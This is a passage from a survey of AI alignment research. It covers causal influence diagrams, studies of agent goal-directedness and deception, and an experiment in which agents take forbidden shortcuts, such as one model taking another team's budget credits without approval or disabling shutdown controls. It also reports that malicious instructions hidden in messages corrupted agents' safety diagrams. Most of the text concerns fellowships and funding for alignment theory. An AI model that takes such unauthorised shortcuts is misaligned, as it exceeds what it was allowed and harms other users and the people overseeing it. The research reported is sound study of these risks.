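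The heights have value of information, so a diagram would predict that the models would measure more carefully than they did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the ranking of models was similar across tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained models to give short answers and finish quickly. The true diagram would then need another utility node for brevity and speed, which the task did not mention as goals.

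These models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. Low scores are also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of goal-directedness. The agent in that study handled instrumental goals well, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it.

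### Intention, deception and shortcuts

A model's behaviour can match an incentive without the incentive being the reason for it. This matters for deception, which by the usual definition involves intentionally causing a false belief. A model that repeats a common mistake can mislead someone without deceiving them.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a causal definition of intention that is meant to cover language agents. An agent can intend an outcome only if its decision influences the outcome and the outcome influences its utility. A control incentive requires the same causal path, but intention concerns the agent's reasons for the decision it actually made. In the recommender example, the original system could intend to make users angry, while the redesigned one could make them angry only as a side effect.

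If deception needs such a path, removing the path should prevent it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) tests this in two simple games, along with a method that monitors for unsafe policies and replaces them with a safe one. The designer knows every path in a small game, but not in a conversation with a language model.

Researchers can test a tool-using agent by changing whether an action is useful and seeing whether the agent still takes it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) does this without diagrams, testing ten models on seven computer tasks that each have an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is running out of budget, and the agent can take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involve disabling shutdown controls or using someone else's account.

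Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, which makes 210 attempts per version. The shortcut was useful in every version except one. These counts follow from the total and the differences between versions that the researchers report:

| Version | Attempts that used the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
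| The same, with a vague policy instead of a clear ban | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The best test of the theory compares the two versions that permitted the shortcut. The shortcut helped with the task in only one of them, so a causal influence diagram of the other has no path from the shortcut to the completed task. Use of the shortcut fell from 17 to 1 when it no longer helped, which is good evidence that agents took the shortcut because it was useful.

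The path test gives the same result for the other seven versions, although their counts range from 3 to 37. It also can't explain the differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash used shortcuts in 17.3% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

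A utility node for obeying the rules would explain GPT-5.5's restraint, but only after the fact. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding the models of the policy cut their use of shortcuts from 13 of 18 attempts to 4, though it didn't change what the shortcut could achieve.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes a related objection, that CID analysis is descriptive, and proposes measuring whether an incentive changes what an agent does. Even a carefully described incentive has no effect if it never enters the agent's decision problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment suggests that the two approaches could be combined, using a diagram to identify which path to cut and an experiment to measure the effect.

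### What a capable agent must have learned

An agent can respond to a causal path only if it has some grasp of the causes involved. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly across a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of how the data arise. The result doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training.

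The delivery robot shows why good decisions reveal knowledge. Suppose an observer varies the value of the detour after the robot has seen the empty road, and finds that the robot switches routes when the detour is worth about 3.4. Since crossing an open bridge is worth 10, the observer can work out, without looking inside the robot, that it assigns a probability of about 0.34 to the bridge being open. Watching an agent adapt to many changes can similarly reveal much more of its model.

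*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can pursue many goals, and gives an algorithm for recovering the agent's world model. It also proves that an optimal short-sighted agent doesn't need to learn how its actions change the state of the world. This fits MONA's aim, but short-sighted training doesn't erase what a language model already learned from text. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to settings that involve chance and that agents can only partly observe.

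These theorems give CID researchers a reason to think that very capable agents will contain something like the chance nodes and arrows of a diagram. They establish less about today's AI models, which are far from robust in the sense that the proofs require. They also don't show that an agent's world model is a separate part of the network that researchers could inspect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one.

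Recovering the arrows wouldn't reveal the utility node either, because two agents could have the same causal model of how posts affect opinions and still have different goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that an AI system acts on a well-specified causal model, but still derives only bounds on what an observer can infer about the system's decisions.

### Who draws the graph

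Everitt, Carey and their co-authors admitted in 2021 that their method requires someone to know the causal relationships. They thought this was less of a problem for AI systems, because many of the arrows follow from the designers' choices. That is true of the reward in MONA, but much less so of an agent with a terminal and an internet connection, which can affect almost anything. A complete diagram would have so many paths that the test would flag nearly every variable, and a smaller one would leave out whatever its author didn't think of. Everitt and colleagues also noted that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, as they do whenever an agent installs a new tool.

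Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had the language model build the causal influence diagram. Before a task, the model lists its possible actions, the relevant facts, and utilities for both helpfulness and safety. A program checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. The researchers then put the diagram into the model's prompt as text, and the model can revise it after every action.

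In one test, a user asked a phone agent to share the latest message, which contained a verification code. GPT-4o asked for the user's consent when it was given a diagram that included a "Privacy Violation" node. With an ordinary safety prompt, it said that it shouldn't share sensitive information and then shared it.

On 35 risky phone tasks, GPT-4o refused 80% with the diagram, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. On 4,050 coding tests, it refused 47% instead of 31%, and the share of successful attacks fell from 54% to 42%. Each action cost about three times as much. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also completed up to 14% fewer of the harmless phone tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask permission before reading messages.

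Revising the diagram mattered a great deal in the phone tests, where GPT-4o refused only 37% of risky tasks if it had to keep its first diagram. In one task, the user asked the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the agent discovered only later that the friend was planning a theft. Revision made almost no difference in the coding tests, where the dangerous code was usually visible from the start.

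This is a promising way to prompt an agent, but it is weak evidence for the theory of incentives. The model reads its diagram as text and never applies the tests for value of information or control. The model is also instructed to name possible harms, so a plain list of harms, updated after each action, might work just as well. Hahm and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

The program that checks the diagram can't verify that its arrows are correct. Hahm and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added incorrect nodes after reading malicious instructions hidden in a message or post. With the diagram, Gemini resisted one of ten such attacks, Qwen resisted three, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted all ten. Someone who controls what a weaker agent reads can therefore alter the diagram meant to protect the agent's user.

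## Refine and the fellowships for conceptual researchers

The programs described so far each began with people who already had an unusual idea. In 2022, a year after his posts on deconfusion, Adam Shimi tried to produce more such people by running Refine, a three-month paid fellowship at the London company Conjecture. He said he wanted researchers "with their own radically different agendas", and he named Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth among his models. Refine was very small, but Shimi later published how many participants had met this goal, which few training programs do.

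### Why Shimi wanted more varied ideas

Shimi explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought no existing approach to alignment looked like a full solution. He also thought the history of science showed that people solve poorly understood problems by combining what they learn from many different attempts. He cited another of Hasok Chang's books, on the chemistry of water, to support this. On this view, a wrong idea can be worth pursuing as a "productive mistake" if people learn something by finding out where it fails.

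Shimi saw several things that kept newcomers from adding to the variety of approaches. Most training placed them under an established researcher, and they absorbed that researcher's way of seeing the problem. Many also believed, wrongly in his view, that they first had to read the whole literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or learn machine learning. Those who started alone got almost no feedback, because it came mainly from personal contacts they didn't have yet.

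Mentoring and feedback are hard to separate, though. A mentor who tells a newcomer that an idea misses the point is also teaching the mentor's view of what the point is. Shimi hoped to limit this with generalist mentors, who would understand the problem well and see strengths and weaknesses in almost any approach. But he was the only such mentor for the first cohort, so five people who were supposed to diverge got most of their guidance from him.

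### What the participants did

The cohort ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, funded it. Participants received free travel and housing, plus a stipend that Shimi had advertised as about $3,000 a month.

Shimi looked first for people who keep trying new approaches until they solve a problem, second for people with access to unfamiliar ideas, and third for people who understand alignment. He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. According to Conjecture, two had been deeply involved with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it.

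The plan began with a reading group on five posts that take different approaches to alignment, including Wentworth's case for agent foundations. Participants would then spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to reason about alignment. For the remaining ten weeks, they would propose an idea, go through its assumptions and limits with Shimi, and either drop it or follow up the questions it raised. Anyone who dropped an idea would still have to write something about it, so that the mistake could be useful.

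*Refine*, an Alignment Forum index page by Ruby and Bagiński, lists some of the results. Bricman wrote about tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, which sounds close to Wentworth's interests. Chin asked what would follow from treating AI safety as an ordinary engineering safety problem, and also wrote "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time". Gietelink Oldenziel wrote "All the posts I will never write".

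### Zero out of five

A few weeks after the cohort finished, Shimi reported the outcome in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment. Shimi scored this 0 out of 5 against the original target.

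He was happy with much of the rest. The participants had published around 25 posts and met many people in the field. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though he also received negative feedback, and some participants had worked on alignment before they came. In a leaving survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

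Shimi thought he had made mistakes in recruitment, selection and the program itself. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for the traits that independent researchers need. Such researchers have to want to start conceptual work immediately, cope with its emotional and financial strain, come up with their own ideas, and change their minds after mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits, but each had at least one to improve.

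The program had consisted mostly of discussing two of Shimi's concepts and giving feedback. He now thought it should have started with explicit exercises, attempts to find flaws in theories of alignment, and a broad survey of existing research. Because participants lacked that grounding, he had spent much of his mentoring time translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

Shimi wanted Refine to protect newcomers from established ways of thinking, and told them that a few key ideas mattered more than knowing the literature. But people who don't know what others have tried will find it hard to tell whether their ideas are new. This partly undermines the case for Refine, though Shimi may still have been right that nobody has to read everything. A tour of the field would help with this, but it would also bring back some of the influence he was trying to avoid.

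Shimi also came to doubt the goal of creating researchers who would look for new directions, because it left them to work out what solving alignment requires. He thought this might be sensible if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But his team at Conjecture was already working on that question, and he considered himself worse at running training programs than most people he knew who did it. He planned no further cohorts.

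### How much a cohort of five can show

Suppose each participant has a probability p of developing a radically different agenda. The probability that none of the five does so is

(1 − p)⁵

A program that produced one such researcher per cohort of five on average (p = 0.2) would score 0 out of 5 about a third of the time. The result is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%, for which the probability of a zero score is below 5%. To cast the same doubt on a 20% rate, Shimi would have needed 14 participants without a success.

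He also made his count very early. Kosoy's agenda dates from 2018, and infra-Bayesianism came two years later. Nobody could expect a comparable program from someone who had worked on an idea for ten weeks.

If Refine's results had been counted later, a generous judge might have given it credit for Leake. In 2023, she founded Orthogonal, a nonprofit that worked on her proposal for defining an AI's goal mathematically, which is also an aim of Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation. Gietelink Oldenziel was one of the people who announced Timaeus that October. Linsefors went back to helping run AI Safety Camp, a training program she had co-founded.

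It is much harder to say how much of this was due to Refine. Shimi had picked these people because they were resourceful, and most of them had already been thinking about alignment. Their survey answers about what they would otherwise have done were guesses. There was no comparison group, though the applicants Shimi narrowly rejected would have made an inexpensive one. If he had followed both groups for three years, he would have learned more about the program than he could from any exit survey, though with five people the answer would still have been rough.

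### Apprentices, outsiders and mathematicians

Other fellowships make different choices about how much freedom to give people and where to find them.

| Program | Design | Cohort size | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | People develop their own ideas with a generalist mentor | 5 (2022) | No radically different agendas within weeks of the end |
| MATS | Fellows work with mentors who have established agendas | 120 (summer 2026) | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field |
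| PIBBSS | Researchers from other fields work with AI safety mentors | About 20 (2026) | More than 73 alumni since 2022 |
| Dovetail | Fellows work on the mathematics of agents | 4 (early 2025); about 4 to 6 planned for the next round | Mostly explanations at first, later an extension of a known theorem |

MATS is the apprenticeship that Shimi contrasted with Refine. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the year Refine ran, and its *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Theory is one of the program's seven tracks. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, leads an agent foundations stream in which fellows have some choice of project but aim to settle on a topic by the second week. According to the stream's description, an applicant's fit is roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

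MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That is a good result, but the figure doesn't separate theorists from the much broader group that MATS trains, and working in the field is an easier target than Refine's. If Shimi had counted everyone who was working on alignment or helping the field grow, Refine's count might have been four out of five.

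There is also weak evidence about why alumni value MATS. It comes from a 2025 MATS alumni survey with 123 respondents. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents named better research or technical skills and 30 named a stronger résumé. The analysis's conclusion that people named skills less often than connections and credentials holds only if one adds together several kinds of connection and credential in its table.

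PIBBSS addresses Shimi's complaint about recruitment by seeking people with doctorates or similar experience in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and economics, and pairing them with mentors from AI safety. Shimi noted in 2022 that even this program had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. PIBBSS stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old name. Its first winter cohort, expected to be about 20 people, is due to start in Cape Town in November 2026.

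PIBBSS describes 12 projects in its review of the 2024 fellowship. Judging by the descriptions, about five were mainly conceptual or mathematical, six studied language models or other networks, and one fellow was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. In one of the mathematical projects, Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, studied the smaller terms in singular learning theory's free-energy formula, which can matter a great deal when data are limited. This was a valuable contribution from an outsider, but it built on an existing theory, so it would not have met Refine's target either.

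Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10. PIBBSS also reported that, compared with 2023, fellows were more senior and their projects dealt more with current machine learning systems and were closer to publication. These changes are probably related, because an experienced scientist with access to a real neural network can finish something in three months. But they move the fellowship away from the speculative ideas that Shimi was looking for.

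### How long it takes to start

Alex Altair, the agent foundations researcher who argued that he can't usefully experiment on current models, leads Dovetail. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he describes a first cohort of four fellows. He chose three from 14 applicants and had worked with the fourth before. He turned down some people because they had too little mathematical skill and others because they had so much that he couldn't help them. A $60,000 LTFF grant funded the project, and by mid-February 2025 he had spent about $24,000 of it on roughly 1,000 hours of research at $25 an hour.

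After three months, the fellows had written four posts that explained existing research, two with small original results and two that set out ideas they had not yet formalised. They had no papers. Altair said bringing people up to speed had taken most of the three months, as it had in an earlier project he led for AI Safety Camp. He extended the fellowship by four months.

Refine may have been too short, an explanation for its result that Shimi didn't give. Altair's fellows worked on an existing agenda, with a leader who could suggest problems, and still needed about three months before they could do much research. Refine's participants had the same amount of time to learn the subject and invent an agenda. Better recruitment and exercises might have helped, but a much longer program would probably have helped more.

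Altair also had trouble supervising four different projects. He couldn't keep up with all the technical details, even for projects he had assigned, and wished he had put people together on fewer problems. The problem is worse for a generalist mentor whose participants each follow their own ideas, because the more original the ideas are, the less the mentor will know about them.

Dovetail redesigned its next round, using a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to offer ten weeks of paid work that it could extend to a year for some fellows. It now estimated that people needed about six weeks to get up to speed, and warned that results usually took longer than ten weeks. One suggested project was to adapt the proof that general agents contain world models. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, the program for early 2026, lists a talk by Santiago Cifuentes on extending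 this proof, apparently the same work as the 2026 paper on partial observability and stochasticity. This success is what one would expect if time is the main constraint, but a single case doesn't show that the longer format caused it.

Mentored programs can also lead to new agendas. MATS lists Timaeus and Simplex among the organisations its alumni co-founded. Timaeus brought singular learning theory into alignment, and Simplex applies computational mechanics, a theory from physics about prediction, to neural networks. These examples suggest that people can learn the established views and still pursue different ideas afterwards, although Shimi worried that mentors would pass on their own assumptions.

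It is also difficult to credit a single program. Gietelink Oldenziel came to Timaeus from Refine, while others on the team had been through MATS. Adam Shai, who co-founded Simplex, had worked on computational mechanics as a PIBBSS affiliate, which is separate from the PIBBSS fellowship. If each program counts the same organisation as a success, adding up their successes overstates their combined achievements.

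### A donor's reasons for supporting PIBBSS

The 2024 argument about feedback at PIBBSS began in the comments under a donor's explanation of a $25,000 grant to the program. The donor, who helped run MATS, gave the money through Manifund, a charity platform that lets selected people, called regranters, choose where to give funds. PIBBSS takes a different approach from MATS, and the donor's reasons for supporting it were mostly about what MATS does badly.

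The donor's main reason for funding PIBBSS was that it supports speculative basic research, which has a low chance of success but could be critical if things go worse than expected, for example if AI systems turn out to be no help with alignment research or their abilities improve very suddenly. The research would also be more useful if powerful AI took longer to arrive than the donor expected. The donor estimated that technical research at MATS was about half basic and half applied, and thought this was the better mix overall. But AI companies and MATS were already supporting so much other work that it made sense for PIBBSS to concentrate on what they neglected.

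The donor also wanted more of the people MATS calls "Connectors", who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new fields. A program to develop them would ideally last 12 to 24 months. MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose fellows to suit mentors rather than for their own ideas. Few employers were looking for Connectors, but successful Connectors often built organisations. This fits what happened at Refine and Dovetail, though the PIBBSS fellowship lasts only three months. PIBBSS had started its affiliate program that year for longer projects.

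The donor thought PIBBSS had a good record, citing Shai's work on computational mechanics, Martín Soto's on decision theory and Gabriel Weil's on making AI companies legally liable for harm. The donor also knew and trusted some of the staff, and thought PIBBSS needed a wider range of funders because the large ones had moved towards applied research.

The donor also had substantial doubts. PIBBSS seemed to be turning towards mainstream interpretability, which the donor thought would be a mistake, and the donor wasn't sure that it selected applicants well. The donor also admitted not knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to leave that to experts, so the grant was partly a bet on the judgment of PIBBSS staff. The donor gave the minimum the project would accept, which left time for other donors to consider it.

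Clem von Stengel, who led the 2024 fellowship and writes online as clem_acs, was more optimistic in what appears to be a reply. Von Stengel argued that a better understanding of agency and learning would be valuable in many scenarios, including ones where AI abilities don't grow explosively, and that basic research benefits from close contact with experiments. If this is right, the shift that worried the donor could improve the research, as long as fellows still choose questions nobody else is asking.

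### Openings for new theorists

In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (February 2025), Kosoy announced a three-month program for two to four people. She wanted mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists who had proved original theorems, and planned to send every applicant a test. Fellows would receive a stipend, weekly calls with her and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe.

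Kosoy's requirements were almost the reverse of Refine's. Shimi thought that a lot of good conceptual work used only basic mathematics, while Kosoy needed people who could extend a difficult existing theory. She had mentored for MATS before, and wrote that many of her research directions were ready for more people to work on in parallel.

Kosoy had described interest in the program as modest, but she said she cancelled it because it lacked funding. She told people who wanted her as a mentor to apply to PIBBSS instead.

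Resolution, now by far the largest organisation in the field, may not make up for this. It says it doesn't plan to recruit early-career researchers who need substantial mentorship, and acknowledges that it may reduce the openings available to them. This is understandable for an organisation that wants results soon, but experienced theorists who join it may have less time to mentor anyone outside. People who leave a fellowship with a promising but unproven idea will then depend more on grants, which Refine had planned to help its participants apply for.

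## What funders paid for and why

In July 2026, Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Vanessa Kosoy's group, CORAL, had reported spending about $400,000 in a year, and the full amount would fund CORAL for about 400 years at that rate. Coefficient Giving's published reasons concern speed and scale more than the merits of particular theories.

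### Resolution's case for a large organisation

Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They include Daniel Murfet and Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, who leads Resolution's research. Resolution dropped the name Sequent two weeks after its June launch because a friend's startup was already using it. The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities, a technique that Watanabe's theory relies on to simplify singular shapes.

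The founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. They want better reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well on long real-world tasks. They plan to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves. They then plan to make real training resemble those assumptions as closely as possible, even if the theorems no longer strictly apply.

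The founders hope that AI models will do much of the work, but models make mistakes that look plausible. They argue that theory helps catch these mistakes because researchers can check an idea against a proof as well as an experiment.

Suppose models propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are right. An experiment that passes 90% of the right ideas and 10% of the wrong ones leaves 9 right ideas among 108. An equally reliable check by proof would then leave about 8 right ideas among 18. The share of right ideas rises from 1% to 8% and then to 45%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

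Resolution's founders wrote in their launch announcement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They qualified this later in the announcement, saying they expect their theories to be so simplified that another experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

The founders also expect their projects to help one another. Timaeus's methods may show when during training developers can best influence a model, but not what they should influence it to do. That might come from scalable oversight, which covers ways of judging work that people can't easily check. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides who is right. A theorem may show that the debaters will be honest once neither can gain by changing strategy. This helps only if training gets them to that point, and researchers might use learning theory to predict whether it will.

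The debate example shows that these research areas depend on each other, but not that their researchers need a single employer. Timaeus and UK AISI's Alignment Team had already worked together as separate organisations. The founders argue that this is too slow, because groups that share ideas every six months would have only about six exchanges if superintelligence arrives in three years.

The more practical reasons for being large are security and compute. AI companies may be unwilling to share their best models with a group that can't keep them secure, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. The founders expect most of their impact to come from successful automation, which uses a lot of compute, though they don't plan any large training runs. They plan to pay staff well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, but can't match the equity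 that AI companies offer.

If Resolution spent the unconditional part of its grant, $108 million, over three years with an average staff of 40, it would spend roughly $900,000 per person per year. CORAL spent about $200,000 per researcher.

The founders concede that no existing theory nonprofit has made "the transition to affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale", and they treat this as a reason to build a bigger one. It is a good reason if the small groups lacked engineers, compute and access to models. But if their theories were too far removed from real networks, a larger group could fail in the same way at greater cost. Timaeus's record fits both explanations, since the group has scaled up its measurements but used tiny transformers in its patterning experiments.

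The founders considered joining an AI company and decided against it. They think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They also want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles to alignment. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed this independence in his newsletter. He thinks today's failures are manageable because companies can observe and work on them, but he wants better alignment techniques before AI systems start building large parts of their successors.

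The comments under the LessWrong copy of Resolution's announcement were mostly favourable too. One reader thought the plan was one of the few remaining ways to succeed, and suggested adding research on what goals a very capable AI should have. Neither this reader nor Clark examined the claim that theory makes automated research more reliable, so their support is better evidence that such an organisation is needed than that it will succeed.

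### Coefficient Giving's reasons

The other $52 million of the grant depends on hiring success and on how much compute Resolution needs. Both conditions concern growth rather than research results. Resolution says six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Pirate Wires (2026) covered the announcement on July 10, so the talks must have started by the end of May, before the public launch. Pirate Wires put the grant at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit. The founders had initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million.

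Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the Resolution grant as the funder's largest ever in AI safety. The head of its AI and biosecurity work writes that AI could transform the world within a few years, and that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new philanthropy and wants the field to be ready to use it. Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

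Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding have grown quickly:

| Period | Amount committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026, expected | More than $1 billion |
| August 2026 alone | $352 million |

Coefficient Giving wants to make large bets from the start where it has high conviction, and gives Resolution as the example, but it doesn't explain its conviction in this case. Urgency is a reason to decide quickly, but it seems to count against funding theory, which has usually taken a long time to affect practice. The grant makes more sense if automation can greatly speed up theory, so Coefficient Giving is betting on that as well as on the founders.

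Other large grants went to groups with a longer record. Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. But Coefficient Giving has also backed another new mathematical project. It took 12 days to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

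Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith he thinks philanthropy suits this work because governments move too slowly and companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. When Coefficient Giving became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, it thought the chance of a huge effect was low but the stakes justified attention.

In 2016 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, was much less enthusiastic about theory than it later became. It had technical advisers review MIRI's papers on agent foundations, and concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. It still gave MIRI $500,000. The next year it gave $3.75 million over three years, after a machine learning researcher reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably.

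The 2016 decision included a technical judgement that outsiders could dispute, even though the grant was only 1/320 the size of Resolution's. Resolution's broader mix of theory and experiments might well have done better in such a review. But Resolution also has an agent foundations team, so Coefficient Giving now indirectly funds the kind of research it once doubted, and a new assessment would show why it changed its mind.

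### CORAL and the other small programs

Kosoy described CORAL's finances in a request on Manifund, the charity platform, that was online by March 2026. Over the previous year, the group's money had come from five sources:

- the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- MIRI
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- a donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a random draw decides who chooses where the money goes

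MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid Kosoy directly rather than the group. MIRI did so even though it had cut back its own alignment research years earlier.

CORAL, which consisted of Kosoy and Alexander Appel, asked for roughly a year's costs of a third researcher. The request raised nothing on Manifund. Nobody commented on it, and it may have failed for reasons other than the merits of the learning-theoretic agenda. Potential donors may not have seen the request, may have lacked the mathematics to judge it, or may have expected CORAL's existing funders to pay.

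*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says there is also a shortage of people who evaluate grants. It estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Moving $30 million would take 150 grants of $200,000 each, so a grantmaker has a strong reason to prefer large proposals, even if a small one would do more good per dollar. A recruiting post has a reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is the main limit on its work.

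Resolution may help a little, because it plans to spend a small part of its grant on outside alignment research and shared infrastructure, and says it will encourage funders to support smaller groups. If it becomes an important source of grants for theorists, its staff will be judging agendas that compete with their own.

John Wentworth has received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, including one in 2021 for tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. Google DeepMind employs Tom Everitt and so pays for much of the research on causal influence diagrams. The company's support gives the researchers easier access to large models, such as Gemini for the MONA experiments, but makes the program depend on one employer's priorities.

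Headcounts for the field are rough. The estimate of one to ten full-time researchers on natural abstractions comes from the annual survey whose latest edition is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. The reviewers say they are not specialists in almost all of the areas they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry. Even ten researchers would be far fewer than Resolution's staff of nearly thirty.

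### The UK Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, a fund that supported many projects at once, before most of the team's members left for Resolution or other work. The fund started in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The $168 million in Coefficient Giving's own figures covers a much broader category.

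The first round eventually awarded £27 million (about $36 million). According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About one application in 13 succeeded, and the average award was £450,000. Resolution's grant is more than four times the size of the whole round.

The fund's learning-theory agenda drew heavily on the programs in this field. UK AISI asked applicants to connect their ideas to trained networks or to practical limits on computation:

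| Idea | Question in the funding agenda |
|---|---|
| Local learning coefficient | Can it predict when a model's abilities or honesty will change sharply? |
| Susceptibilities | What change in the training data would produce a chosen change in behaviour? |
| Ambiguous online learning | Does the ambiguous Littlestone dimension predict how well a deep network resists attempts to bypass its safety training? |
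| Kosoy's search for a frugal prior | Is there a simplicity-based prior for which planning and regret can be computed in polynomial time? |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Can it detect when two parts of a network begin to model each other as agents with private goals? |

Experiments could give negative answers to the first three questions, which makes them good questions to fund. For example, if the ambiguous Littlestone dimension predicted resistance to attack better than the ordinary one, even people who doubt Kosoy's alignment plan would have a reason to use her theory. The agenda also included finding regret bounds that hold when there are traps and without assuming realizability, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the existing theorems.

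Of the three awards UK AISI highlighted, one went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to a group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and access to information affect incentives. Among other things, the group will examine what happens when designers can make an AI system forget. This resembles the research on causal influence diagrams, which also looks for changes to a system's situation that would remove a bad incentive.

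The remaining award, to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, bears most directly on singular learning theory. Researchers usually can't predict which solution an ordinary optimiser will find. The Stanford group will test an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which is designed to follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large networks, researchers could calculate which solutions are likely, and this could narrow the gap between Bayesian theory and real training. Timaeus uses the free-energy formula to argue that training may favour simple, misaligned solutions over complex, aligned ones, and the group also wants to see whether it can steer training towards the aligned ones.

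OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's researchers are well placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. OpenAI wants outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas, partly in case today's main methods stop working as AI improves. It therefore values research that is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as its own. OpenAI had no influence over which projects received money.

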